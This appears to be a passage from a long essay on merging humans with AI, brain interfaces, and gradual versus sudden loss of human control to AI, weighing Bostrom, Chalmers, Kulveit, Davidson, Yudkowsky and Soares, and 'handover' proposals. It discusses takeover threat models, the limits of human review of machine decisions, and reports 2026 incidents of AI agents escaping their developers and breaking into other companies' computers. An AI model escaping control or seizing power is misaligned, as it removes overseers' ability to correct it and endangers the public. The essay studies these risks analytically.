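In a passage quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, Clark holds that human thinking remains centred on the organism even when it extends beyond it, and that the brain is "currently the most active element". The word "currently" leaves room for this to change. The same review questions whether the human has to be at the centre, and considers "human-extended machine cognition". If the chatbot asks the baker to taste a sample of bread because it can't taste, then by Clark and Chalmers' rule the baker's tongue might be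 part of the chatbot's thinking. Even if the extended-mind thesis shows that the two form a single system, it doesn't show which of them runs it.

### What Neuralink and Merge Labs have achieved

Neuralink wants its brain interface first to restore independence to patients with unmet medical needs, and later to "unlock human potential". Its progress so far has been medical. In January 2024 a surgeon removed a piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex. Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident, can now play chess on his laptop by moving the pieces with his thoughts, as Vance describes.

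The number of participants in Neuralink's trials grew from 12 in September 2025 to 21 in January 2026, according to Reuters, and passed 30 by November. Neuralink's implant has turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words, in the voice the patient had before falling ill (Myle, *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*). In November, regulators allowed a pivotal trial for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, as Silverman notes.

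Arbaugh's chess also shows how far the implant is from the merger Musk has in mind. Arbaugh chooses the move and the implant transmits it, but it does not bring a chess program's analysis into his thinking.

Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is trying a different method. Its founders told the technology publication Core Memory that existing interfaces reach too few neurons and require too much surgery for most people ever to want one. The company announced itself in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Altman has said he would "like to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it" (Landymore, *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves*).

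The company plans to use ultrasound, which can penetrate many centimetres into the brain, whereas the most ambitious electrodes go in only a few millimetres. Ultrasound alone gives a weak picture of what neurons are doing, so the company also wants to put proteins into the neurons to make their activity easier to detect. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* explains that this would presumably require gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might be outside the head. Mikhail Shapiro, one of the founders, says that ultrasound could change brain activity as well as read it, which a two-way merger would need.

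None of this has yet produced a working interface. The *Merge Ultrasound BCI* entry in BCI Intel's industry tracker lists the project as pre-clinical, with no published human data. The company plans to start with patients, like its rivals, and eventually to make something for as many people as possible.

If merging succeeds, it may not stay optional for long. Bloomberg's *Altman's Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that entrepreneurs and investors expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains to take advantage of advanced AI. An accountant whose colleagues all have implants could refuse one, but would struggle to find work, as an accountant who refused to use a computer would today. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure on firms that insist on human approval.

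### Whether joining produces shared goals

Altman's hope for "one team" assumes that people and machines, once joined, will want the same things or at least care about each other. A good connection alone would not ensure this, and his own essay contains evidence against the assumption. He wrote that the algorithms behind phones and feeds "optimize for what their creators tell them to optimize for", in ways that no human could figure out. He had become extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist, and he found himself angry and unhappy more often. He considered this already part of the merge. The feeds were built to hold attention that he wanted back, and a closer connection could have made them harder to resist.

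The merger also involves a third party, the company that supplies the machine part. That company can change the baker's chatbot whenever it likes, whereas nobody but Otto can rewrite his notebook overnight. Clark and Chalmers noted that if minds extend into the world, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On that view, an update to the chatbot could be something like unrequested brain surgery. People who accept the extended-mind thesis therefore have a strong reason to care about who owns the machine part.

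Brain interfaces add another difficulty because the software has to guess what the user wants. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes future AI that can "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". Suppose the baker wants to order from the old mill, and the brain signal favours the old mill over the new one by 3 to 2. The software has learned from other customers to expect the new mill by 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 8 to 3 for the new mill, so the software orders from there. If a clearer signal favoured the old mill by 20 to 1, the combined odds would be 5 to 1 for the old mill, and the baker would get the right flour. Better interfaces could therefore make software follow people's wishes more faithfully, if its makers want it to.

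Defenders of merging can reply that ordinary people don't have a single set of goals either. Altman wanted both to put his phone down and to pick it up. We don't usually say that somebody with a bad habit has been taken over, so perhaps a merged mind needs only as much unity as an ordinary one. That is a fair point about unity, but unlike a bad habit, the machine part of a merged mind may belong to a company that profits from it and can keep improving it.

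A better reply compares merging with the alternative. Altman called merging the best case, and he could concede that joined parties may disagree but still prefer a superhuman AI that is connected to people over one that isn't. A system in constant contact with someone's mind would have much more evidence of what that person wants, and the person might catch its mistakes sooner.

An AI system would have to be fairly well aligned before anyone could safely connect it to a brain. If people can build such a system, they can probably use it safely with a keyboard. Connecting a badly aligned system would give it access to their brains. Defenders of merging could answer that alignment comes in degrees and that close contact might make a fairly well-aligned system better aligned. That may be true, but nobody can test it until an interface can bring an AI's reasoning into someone's thinking.

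Such an interface may also come too late. Alex Blania, another founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that the work "will probably take many years". He became interested in it while thinking about the arrival, possibly very soon, of AI with general human-level abilities. If that AI comes first, people will have to deal with it using the kinds of merging they already have, which for most people means a phone and a chatbot.

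## Merging as a slow replacement of the human part

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes Kurzweil's forecast that the machine part of a merged mind will become capable enough to simulate the biological part and understand it fully. This is a reason to worry about merging, because a mind that can completely simulate its human part could function without that part.

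### Minds that outsource themselves

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how ordinary economic choices could gradually replace the human part of a mind. In his scenario, people have learned to copy human minds into computers (mind uploading), and some uploads make many copies of themselves. Researchers then learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload no longer has to know arithmetic, because it can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts. It can hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it leaves even its personal decisions to an executive module, which scans its goals and manages its assets accordingly.

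Each purchase makes sense to the buyer. Some uploads would rather keep doing these things themselves, and Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans. They get less done than their competitors, so they lose out. Eventually no human kind of mind may be left, and perhaps no conscious being at all. Such a society could be immensely rich and contain structures far more intelligent than any person, but Bostrom calls it "uninhabited" because nobody would be there to benefit. He fears the loss of consciousness, and has no objection to conscious minds made of silicon.

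Kulveit and colleagues describe competition that replaces people within institutions, whereas in Bostrom's scenario it replaces functions within a single mind. Bostrom also distinguishes two ways conscious minds could lose out. They might run out of resources and die, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. These outcomes roughly match what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute and relative disempowerment.

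Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence about whether any of this will happen. If a language module works well only with the arithmetic module it developed alongside, the most efficient unit might stay about the size of a human mind. Play and music might also survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. But such displays would be unnecessary if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, just as lenders judge borrowers by bank statements rather than expensive watches.

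Bostrom's remedy is to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their functions. He doubts that people would pay for this voluntarily, since each could leave the expense to everyone else. A country that adopted the policy alone would fall behind its rivals, so he concludes that only a *singleton* could make it work. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, and because it could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship, the remedy might not reassure people who fear a permanent loss of control.

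The scenario also depends on very fast copying. Uploads that outsource more could double their numbers in days, but people who use chatbots don't have children any faster than people who don't. Among people as they are now, the competition would mostly be between businesses, and an owner whose business failed would still have a mind.

### Whether implants would let the human part keep up

Bostrom returned to merging in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to make people superintelligent. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought that implants carried substantial health risks and would struggle to compete with the senses people already have. He also thought the brain probably had other bottlenecks. The retina can already send the brain nearly 10 million bits of information per second. More data would not make anyone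 think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved, and those parts make up almost the whole brain. An engineer who could build a substitute for all of them would have built a human-level AI, which could run outside the body.

Bostrom's figure for the retina concerns information entering the brain, while Musk complains mainly about how slowly it comes out. A better interface could help with the slow output, but the baker would still have to understand a thousand offers of flour.

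Russell is more hopeful about the engineering. He acknowledges that nobody knows how the brain carries out its higher functions, or therefore where to connect a device to assist them. But the brain quickly learns to interpret the signals from a cochlear implant, which replaces the function of the cochlea, the hearing organ in the inner ear. People once assumed they would have to understand how the cochlea analyses sound before they could replace it. Russell thinks the brain might learn to use extra memory in the same way.

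Russell's main objection is that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". This is a good reason to try to build AI that nobody needs surgery to survive, though it doesn't show that merging would fail.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a paper he published in 2010, David Chalmers thinks people would probably have to replace their brains eventually to match the speed of machines. He considers a gradual method in which a tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate its behaviour, and takes its place once the imitation is good enough. The neighbouring neurons carry on as before, and robots repeat the process until no neurons remain. If every substitute does exactly what the original did, the patient behaves exactly as before and, Chalmers writes,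 "need not notice that any uploading has taken place".

Chalmers asks what would happen to the patient's conscious experience. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron, or some tiny part of one, would end that experience entirely, which he finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, the patient might at some stage see only in black and white but still praise the colours of a sunset, and apparently mean it. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience. He concludes that full consciousness most probably remains throughout.

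The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything important that a neuron does, and philosophers who consider consciousness essentially biological reject its conclusion. Measurement can't settle the dispute because nobody has a device that detects consciousness. Chalmers predicts that few people will doubt the consciousness of friends who behave normally after having part of their brain replaced. He is probably right, but the friends would be just as convincing if they felt nothing.

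### Whether the same person survives

The mind at the end of the process might be conscious but belong to a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who is molecule-for-molecule identical to him and has the same kinds of experience. If somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So even a perfect argument that consciousness continues would leave open whether the original person survives.

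To test this, he supposes that Dave has 1 per cent of his brain replaced every month with circuits that work the same way. After 100 months nothing of the original brain is left. It seems natural to say that Dave survives each month's operation. But if each operation leaves the same person, then the person after 100 months is still Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say which operation killed him. With smaller replacements, they might have to say that losing one neuron can kill a person.

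Similar reasoning would prove that you can never destroy a heap of sand by removing grains. Critics can therefore reply that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. Chalmers answers that ordinary brains also replace their matter over the years, so if the critics are right, we may all be dying slowly in the same sense. He considers gradual uploading the safest kind and is reasonably confident that people would survive it, though he finds personal identity very puzzling.

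The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), a Nautilus excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, she warns that people who enhance their brains may end their lives "unbeknownst to them". A chip might replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness without being conscious itself. Even if consciousness survived, so many changes might accumulate that the result was a different person.

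Whether this would happen depends on what a person is. If people are essentially their bodies and brains, replacing the brain ends the person, even if it happens gradually. If they are essentially their memories and psychology, replacing the brain's material does not end the person, but radically changing how they think might. If the self is an illusion, there was no self to lose. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 per cent favoured a psychological view and 17 per cent a biological one. When asked about a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter, 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death.

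Schneider argues mainly against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing, which she attributes to Kurzweil. Her example is Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. He leaves the scanner still ill, while the android begins the life he paid for. Because both have Jake's pattern but can't both be Jake, Schneider suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time.

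That objection is strong against copying a mind but much weaker against a gradual merger. Someone who gets one implant after another never jumps from one place to another, and the process doesn't produce a second person who claims to be them. Schneider's worry about too many changes still applies, but she gives no way to tell how many would be too many.

### Losing consciousness, identity or control

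Neither Chalmers's argument nor Schneider's settles who would be in control. The baker is conscious and still the same person, but may no longer run the bakery. If Schneider is right, Sullivan's android is someone new, but it may be conscious and fully in charge of its own life.

Suppose the biological view is correct and Dave's circuits feel nothing. After 100 months his experience has ended, but the system with his name still makes every choice he would have made, including how to vote and what orders to give any AI it uses. Nobody could detect the loss from his behaviour. It would be terrible for Dave, but it isn't much like a takeover because it changes no decisions.

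Chalmers's replacement goes unnoticed because he assumes that each new part does exactly what the old part did. But people buy AI to do things they can't do, or to do things better than they can. An upload that rents an arithmetic module gets different answers from before, and its friends could notice the difference, though they would probably see it as an improvement. Replacing neurons with exact duplicates is therefore a poor model of how control might shift.

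### Counting judgements

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the human part could shrink without losing anything. Suppose the human part of a merged mind makes 100 judgements a day and always will. The machine part also starts at 100 a day, but its number doubles every year. After *n* years the human share is

100 / (100 + 100 × 2ⁿ) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

| Years | Machine judgements a day | Human share |
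|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 33% |
| 3 | 800 | 11% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 3% |
| 10 | 102,400 | 0.1% |

The human part does as much work on the last day as on the first, but its share of the total falls by 17 percentage points in the first year and by only 0.1 points in the tenth. Someone tracking the share would therefore see the least change at the end.

The 0.1 per cent does not measure how much control the person has left. Someone who sets a thermostat to 19 degrees makes one decision, and the device may then switch the boiler on and off thousands of times in a winter, but the room is still as warm as that person wanted. On the other hand, an official who approves every recommendation from a model may control none of the decisions despite making half of them.

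A better test is whether events would change if the person wanted something different. If the baker decided to sell only rye bread, would the shop do so? Musk's picture of merging, as Russell quotes it, relies on a similar idea. Musk hopes AI will relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a set of older brain structures involved in emotion and motivation. The cortex does a great deal of reasoning to serve hunger and affection, so a small part of a mind can direct a much larger one. But the cortex can also overrule the limbic system, as when a hungry person keeps to a diet.

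The share still matters for checking the machine's work, because finding out whether the machine is pursuing the person's goals can take far more judgements than setting them. Suppose that after ten years the person spends all 100 daily judgements on reviewing the machine's decisions, chosen at random. If 1 per cent of those decisions are bad, the person has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one each day. If the machine makes just one disastrous decision a day, the daily chance of finding it is about 0.1 per cent, and the person would need nearly three years on average to find one.

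The goals also have to remain the person's own. Bostrom's executive module reads its owner's goals instead of waiting for instructions. This could be convenient, but owners who no longer have to state their goals may stop thinking about them.

### Changes that people already survive

Defenders of merging can reply that people change enormously even without it. Kurzweil, quoted in Nautilus, compares himself to the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks, which can last for years while the water is always new. Chalmers thinks a person would also survive enhancement if engineers overhauled the mind one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

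The comparison with growing up is a fairly convincing reply about identity. Anyone who thinks a slow merger must kill the person who undergoes it has to explain why growing up did not. The comparison is less informative about consciousness, because all the changes people have survived so far took place in living brains and so give no evidence about what silicon can feel.

The reply is weakest on control. A person can survive every step of a long change and still end up with aims that would have appalled them at the start. We usually accept this in individuals, partly because their friends and relatives have changed in other directions and can object. If most people bought their upgrades from the same few companies, they might all change in the same direction, and hardly anyone would be left to object. Bostrom points out that a population keeps its values over a very long time only if as many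 people drift back towards them as drift away. In his scenario, those who drift back spend time on things like knitting their own cardigans, and they get outcompeted.

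## The view that a gradual, unnoticed loss of control is unlikely

In Bostrom's scenario, people who fall behind more efficient minds gradually drop out of the economy without resisting. In the past, people who lost out to machines have often gone on strike or smashed them. Some sceptics therefore think that people would notice a gradual loss of control and resist it. Others doubt that it would happen at all, or expect a sudden takeover to interrupt it.

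### Whether society would react

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' paper and Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis rely entirely on positive feedback, in which each change makes more of the same change likely. He argues that they leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction against it. For example, an office that replaces its staff with AI puts pressure on other offices to do the same, but it also angers the clerks it replaced, who may sue, march or vote.

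An example with invented numbers shows how much the strength of opposition could matter. Suppose AI makes 10 per cent of a country's important decisions and that share grows by a fifth every year. It passes 60 per cent after ten years and reaches 100 per cent in the thirteenth. Now suppose opposition takes one percentage point off the growth rate for every percentage point of decisions that AI makes. Growth stops when the share reaches 20 per cent. If opposition is half as strong, the share levels off at 40 per cent. If it is a tenth as strong, the share is still growing by 10 per cent a year when it reaches 100 per cent, so opposition only delays that result. Jedlička is surely right that there would be some opposition, but he doesn't try to measure how strong it would be.

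His criticism is also a little unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider corrections, such as taxing AI profits, and argue that these move the problem somewhere else. But they mostly leave out people fighting back. As Jedlička notes, they discuss revolution only briefly and assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent one.

Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the course of events, starting with interpretation. People respond to what they believe AI is doing, even if they are wrong. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, when a company lays people off, whether the public blames AI may matter more than whether AI was the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the fall in young people's employment, but a 23-year-old who can't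 find a job may vote as if it did. People can also fail to notice when AI is the cause. A mill that loses the baker's orders may blame a cheaper rival and never learn that a chatbot made the choice.

These beliefs have larger effects when people organise around them. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters demanded rules to protect them from AI. Jedlička thinks such resistance may grow, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

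Everyone would notice a conflict like that, but the opponents of AI might lose it. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had some bargaining power because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that workers will lose this kind of power.

Countries may also react differently. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear global, permanent disempowerment. If one large region kept people in charge of its offices, its neighbours could see what they had given up. The usual reply is that such a region would fall behind its competitors. How far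 behind depends on how much human decision-making costs, which nobody yet knows.

Another mechanism is path dependence, in which an early choice restricts later ones. In 1846 the British parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped to establish the British one as the standard. Early decisions about who may modify AI models, or what the models may refuse to do, could also have lasting effects. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of smooth change, but not a reason to worry less about losing control, because path dependence also makes it harder for a country to go back once it has built its tax office around AI.

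Psychological mechanisms can also lead people either to accept AI's influence or to resist it. Jedlička describes a study in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up with such attachments might defend AI against its critics. But psychologists have also found that people who feel their freedom is threatened become motivated to restore it, a response called reactance. A teenager might rebel against an AI tutor that is always watching. The baker probably wouldn't rebel against the chatbot, because it has forbidden nothing and the baker can still overrule it.

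### A break that comes before the technology

Jedlička's own proposal is that society might change abruptly before AI does. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far, perhaps by improving itself, that it transforms the world. A *social singularity* is an abrupt change in society caused by people expecting that point. It happens when people's responses to the AI they expect go beyond protest or regulatory delay and become powerful enough to redirect how AI is developed, used or governed.

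Belief in a forecast of machine control could help prevent it from coming true, even if the forecast was accurate at first. For example, voters convinced that machines will be running everything within five years might elect a government that closes the largest data centres, so that the machines never arrive. Jedlička also allows for a worse sequence, in which people ignore the warnings and the technology arrives anyway.

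By late 2026 there were some signs of such a reaction. *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026), from the radio station KLCC, described the world as waking up to warnings that rogue AI could kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned of human extinction from AI for over two decades, reported that AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees had called for a possible slowdown. jefftk, who had been to a protest the day before, wrote in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026) that opponents of AI have marched in London and San Francisco.

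These reactions fit Jedlička's idea that expectations can themselves have effects. But much of the alarm is about AI that escapes and kills people, and measures against that might do nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment. For example, a government could ban the training of more capable models while its tax office kept approving whatever existing models recommended.

Jedlička mainly denies that the change would be smooth and unopposed. He accepts that it could continue for a long time, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, before unrest suddenly broke out, and that the authorities might permanently determine a society's path if they suppressed the unrest. He thinks an unnoticed loss of control is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

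### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic doubt, because they expect people to stay in control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society profoundly. After a better AI method is invented, somebody has to turn it into a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories to suit them.

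Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI by giving it tasks, monitoring it and checking its output. They think firms have a commercial reason to do this, since a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes. In a later restatement, they stress that AI has its effects when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, organisations and governments have many opportunities to influence those effects. They think this would still be true if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system.

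The process Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't have to be fast, so slow adoption is a weaker argument against it than against a takeover next year. A change that takes forty years might even be harder to notice, since few people would clearly remember how things worked at the beginning.

The main disagreement is over whether the people who supervise AI would control it. The Dutch childcare-benefit affair provides evidence for both sides. The model gave no reasons for its choices, so the officials responsible for reviewing them had little control over it. But the false accusations eventually came to light. A system that made fairly good decisions for reasons nobody understood would be much less likely to cause a scandal.

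### Whether small replacements would be enough

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts that people could lose control but doubts that many small replacements would be enough to cause it. In 2025 he argued that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on either badly aligned AI or power concentrated among a few people.

The argument is roughly that if every AI system does what its owner wants, the owners still control the economy even when the systems run all of it. If there are only a few owners, most of humanity has lost power, but to other people rather than to AI. If the owners lose control too, some of the systems must have stopped doing what their owners want. Kulveit and two of his co-authors, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, disputed this in an exchange about the economy, culture and the state.

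Davidson expects that people without wages could live on investments or on taxes from AI profits. They would not have to understand the new economy, because AI could invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money now. Kulveit repeated the paper's warnings about relying on shares or on the state. When Davidson objected that property already depends on the state, the other side replied that wages limit the damage, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may not be able to buy food.

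Davidson's opponents also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies, however good the advice they received. This is a real obstacle, but the same rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who are allowed to invest, so the example supports Davidson's claim about concentrated power more than the claim that humans would lose power to AI.

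Davidson argued that people who had most of the money would probably keep their cultural influence too. They would own the AI systems that made films and wrote news, and would avoid systems that made their lives worse. Kulveit thought this got the order wrong, because culture helps determine what people want to buy. He gave the example of people with very little money whose anonymous social media accounts influence the opinions of some of the richest people in the world.

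Davidson replied that people would still own the AI systems that had such influence. But owners don't always use their property to spread ideas they believe in. A company might produce whatever gets the most clicks, and its shareholders might dislike the result but still accept the dividends. A better argument on Davidson's side is that there may be a limit to how engaging content can get. If AI can approach that limit cheaply, groups that defend human interests could compete for attention with 1 per cent of their opponents' budget, though this would help only if people wanted to hear what the groups had to say.

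The hardest question is whom a government's AI would serve. Kulveit sees two possibilities. If the AI serves the institution, officials will come to approve whatever it proposes, and no human will have much real power. If it serves particular people, such as a president, a republic will become a personal dictatorship, and many officials and citizens would fight that. Kulveit assumes the first, and thinks that even today the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than they control it.

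Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see a gradual loss of control coming and change the AI systems' goals. He also asked why AI that served a state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, which include protecting its people. If the constitution says that the government exists for its citizens, a well-aligned system might take this more seriously than some ministers do. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a state's official aims often differ from its incentives. A system trained to make a ministry successful could learn to protect the ministry's budget and reputation.

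The reply also described a bargain that seems to fit neither of Davidson's conditions. Leaders who are racing each other might let AI make them rich and powerful for a hundred years, on the understanding that it would then take over everything they owned. Every leader who accepted would put pressure on the others, since anyone who lost the race now would have nothing to protect later. No AI system disobeys anyone in this scenario, and no small group of people ends up in charge. Davidson agreed that competition could push people into handing over power, but preferred to describe this as pressure to hand over power to misaligned AI. He has a point, because the outcome is terrible only if the AI pursues terrible goals once it is free to choose.

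Part of this dispute is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit thinks disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted and handled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He agrees that it would not happen if AI carried out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson would be much less worried if AI met just the first, weaker standard.

Davidson's doubt is about what would cause a loss of control, and has little to do with whether people would notice it. But it does affect whether the loss should be called an AI takeover. If a few people ruled everyone else through obedient machines, that would be a human takeover, even though most citizens might be just as powerless as they would be under AI.

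### Whether something sudden would come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect humanity to lose control suddenly to a *superintelligence*, an AI that substantially surpasses people in every ability. They give their reasons in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which they wrote with colleagues.

Proponents of this view first argue that AI won't stop at the human level. In about a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of human strategy and surpassed every human player in three days. Computers also have physical advantages. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, and developers can add computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the human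 birth canal limits the size of our brains.

The last step is self-improvement. An AI that is good at designing AI could build a better designer, which could then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. *The Problem* argues that the resulting system would very probably have goals that people did not intend, and that the expected outcome is human extinction.

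If this is right, gradual disempowerment may not have time to happen. Even the fastest decline in Sahoo's simulation took 15 years, whereas jefftk cites an AI Futures Project forecast that an intelligence explosion will start in 2027. Both figures are uncertain, but the comparison shows why Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that people are becoming dependent on AI and still consider this dependence a secondary danger.

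Go is an imperfect guide to how quickly AI could learn to run or overthrow a government. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play an enormous number of games against itself and learn from each one. Nobody can run a ministry millions of times to find out what works. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, traces the theory of a sudden intelligence explosion mostly to writing from 2005 to 2008. The theory may still be correct, but it does not rest mainly on observations of the AI systems people now use.

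Those who expect slower progress add that dangerous AI would first cause smaller and more frequent accidents, which people could learn from. The events of 2026 are a partial test of this claim. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that escaped their developers' control, reached the internet and broke into other companies' computers. The public learned how serious this was only some time later. The incidents show that AI can act against its makers' wishes on a large scale without destroying humanity, and that people do find out.

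Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect such accidents to be enough. The book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, argues that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any warning has to come from a weaker system. It adds that people may draw the wrong lesson from such a warning. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build better defences. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, many people are still waiting for more evidence partly because AI does much less harm now than it might do later. The social reaction Jedlička describes could therefore address the wrong problem.

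Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, takes the recent incidents seriously but doubts they foreshadow AI overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks hard power is much more difficult to seize than many people suggest. He quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's account of how a takeover might happen, in which companies hand more and more work to AI agents, and the agents come to control an AI company and the development of its future systems. By then, in her account, governments and armies may depend completely on those systems.

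Someone who expects a takeover like this can accept that reliance on AI will grow and that its early stages could pass unnoticed, but thinks the slow process would be interrupted before it finished. If Steckler is right that a seizure would probably fail, the slow process has more time to continue.

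## Handing control to AI knowingly and by choice

Most people who expect a gradual loss of control to AI regard it as a failure to be prevented. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in "Against Against Handover" that people might do well to give up control on purpose. By early December leaders of several AI companies had publicly rejected the idea, and critics were debating whether they meant it.

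This view is now called *handoverism*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, reports that Alexander distinguishes it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AI in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible.

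### Government as a service

Alexander treats government as a service. People let machines take over services that machines provide better, as they did with operating lifts. On this view, they may do the same with government.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) describes similar reasoning at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The argument is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control starts to look irrational, or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, or not at all.

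But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination. Governments decide which services to provide and who pays for them, and people disagree about this even when they have the same information. Customers can also leave a bad supplier, and voters can dismiss a bad government. Even if an AI government were excellent at first, people would need to know whether they could still remove it fifty years later.

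### Five versions of handover

Parekh lists Alexander's five versions of handover as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" refers to the ideology of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Turkey's army later saw itself as the guardian of his principles and removed elected governments more than once. "Night Watchman" refers to the night-watchman state, which does little except protect people from violence, theft and fraud.

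Parekh places the five on a scale that starts with today's human rule and ends with God. The night watchman comes close to the far end because a ruler with few duties can still have enormous power. Voters could dismiss a president, human or not, if the constitution still worked, but they couldn't dismiss a watchman strong enough to defeat every attempt to disarm it.

According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Alexander seems to favour the fifth version, in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". This would avoid the problem of Wiener's bottle factory, because nobody would have to specify a purpose exactly right. But everything would depend on the AI's alignment, since people could no longer count on a vote, a court or an off switch to correct a mistake.

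Alexander is in no hurry for this to happen. He still supports a global pause in AI development, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in the otherwise critical *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*.

### The slower route in *AI 2040*

Teslo considers the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published this scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Meanwhile, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which is modelled on nuclear deterrence but has computing power as the target.

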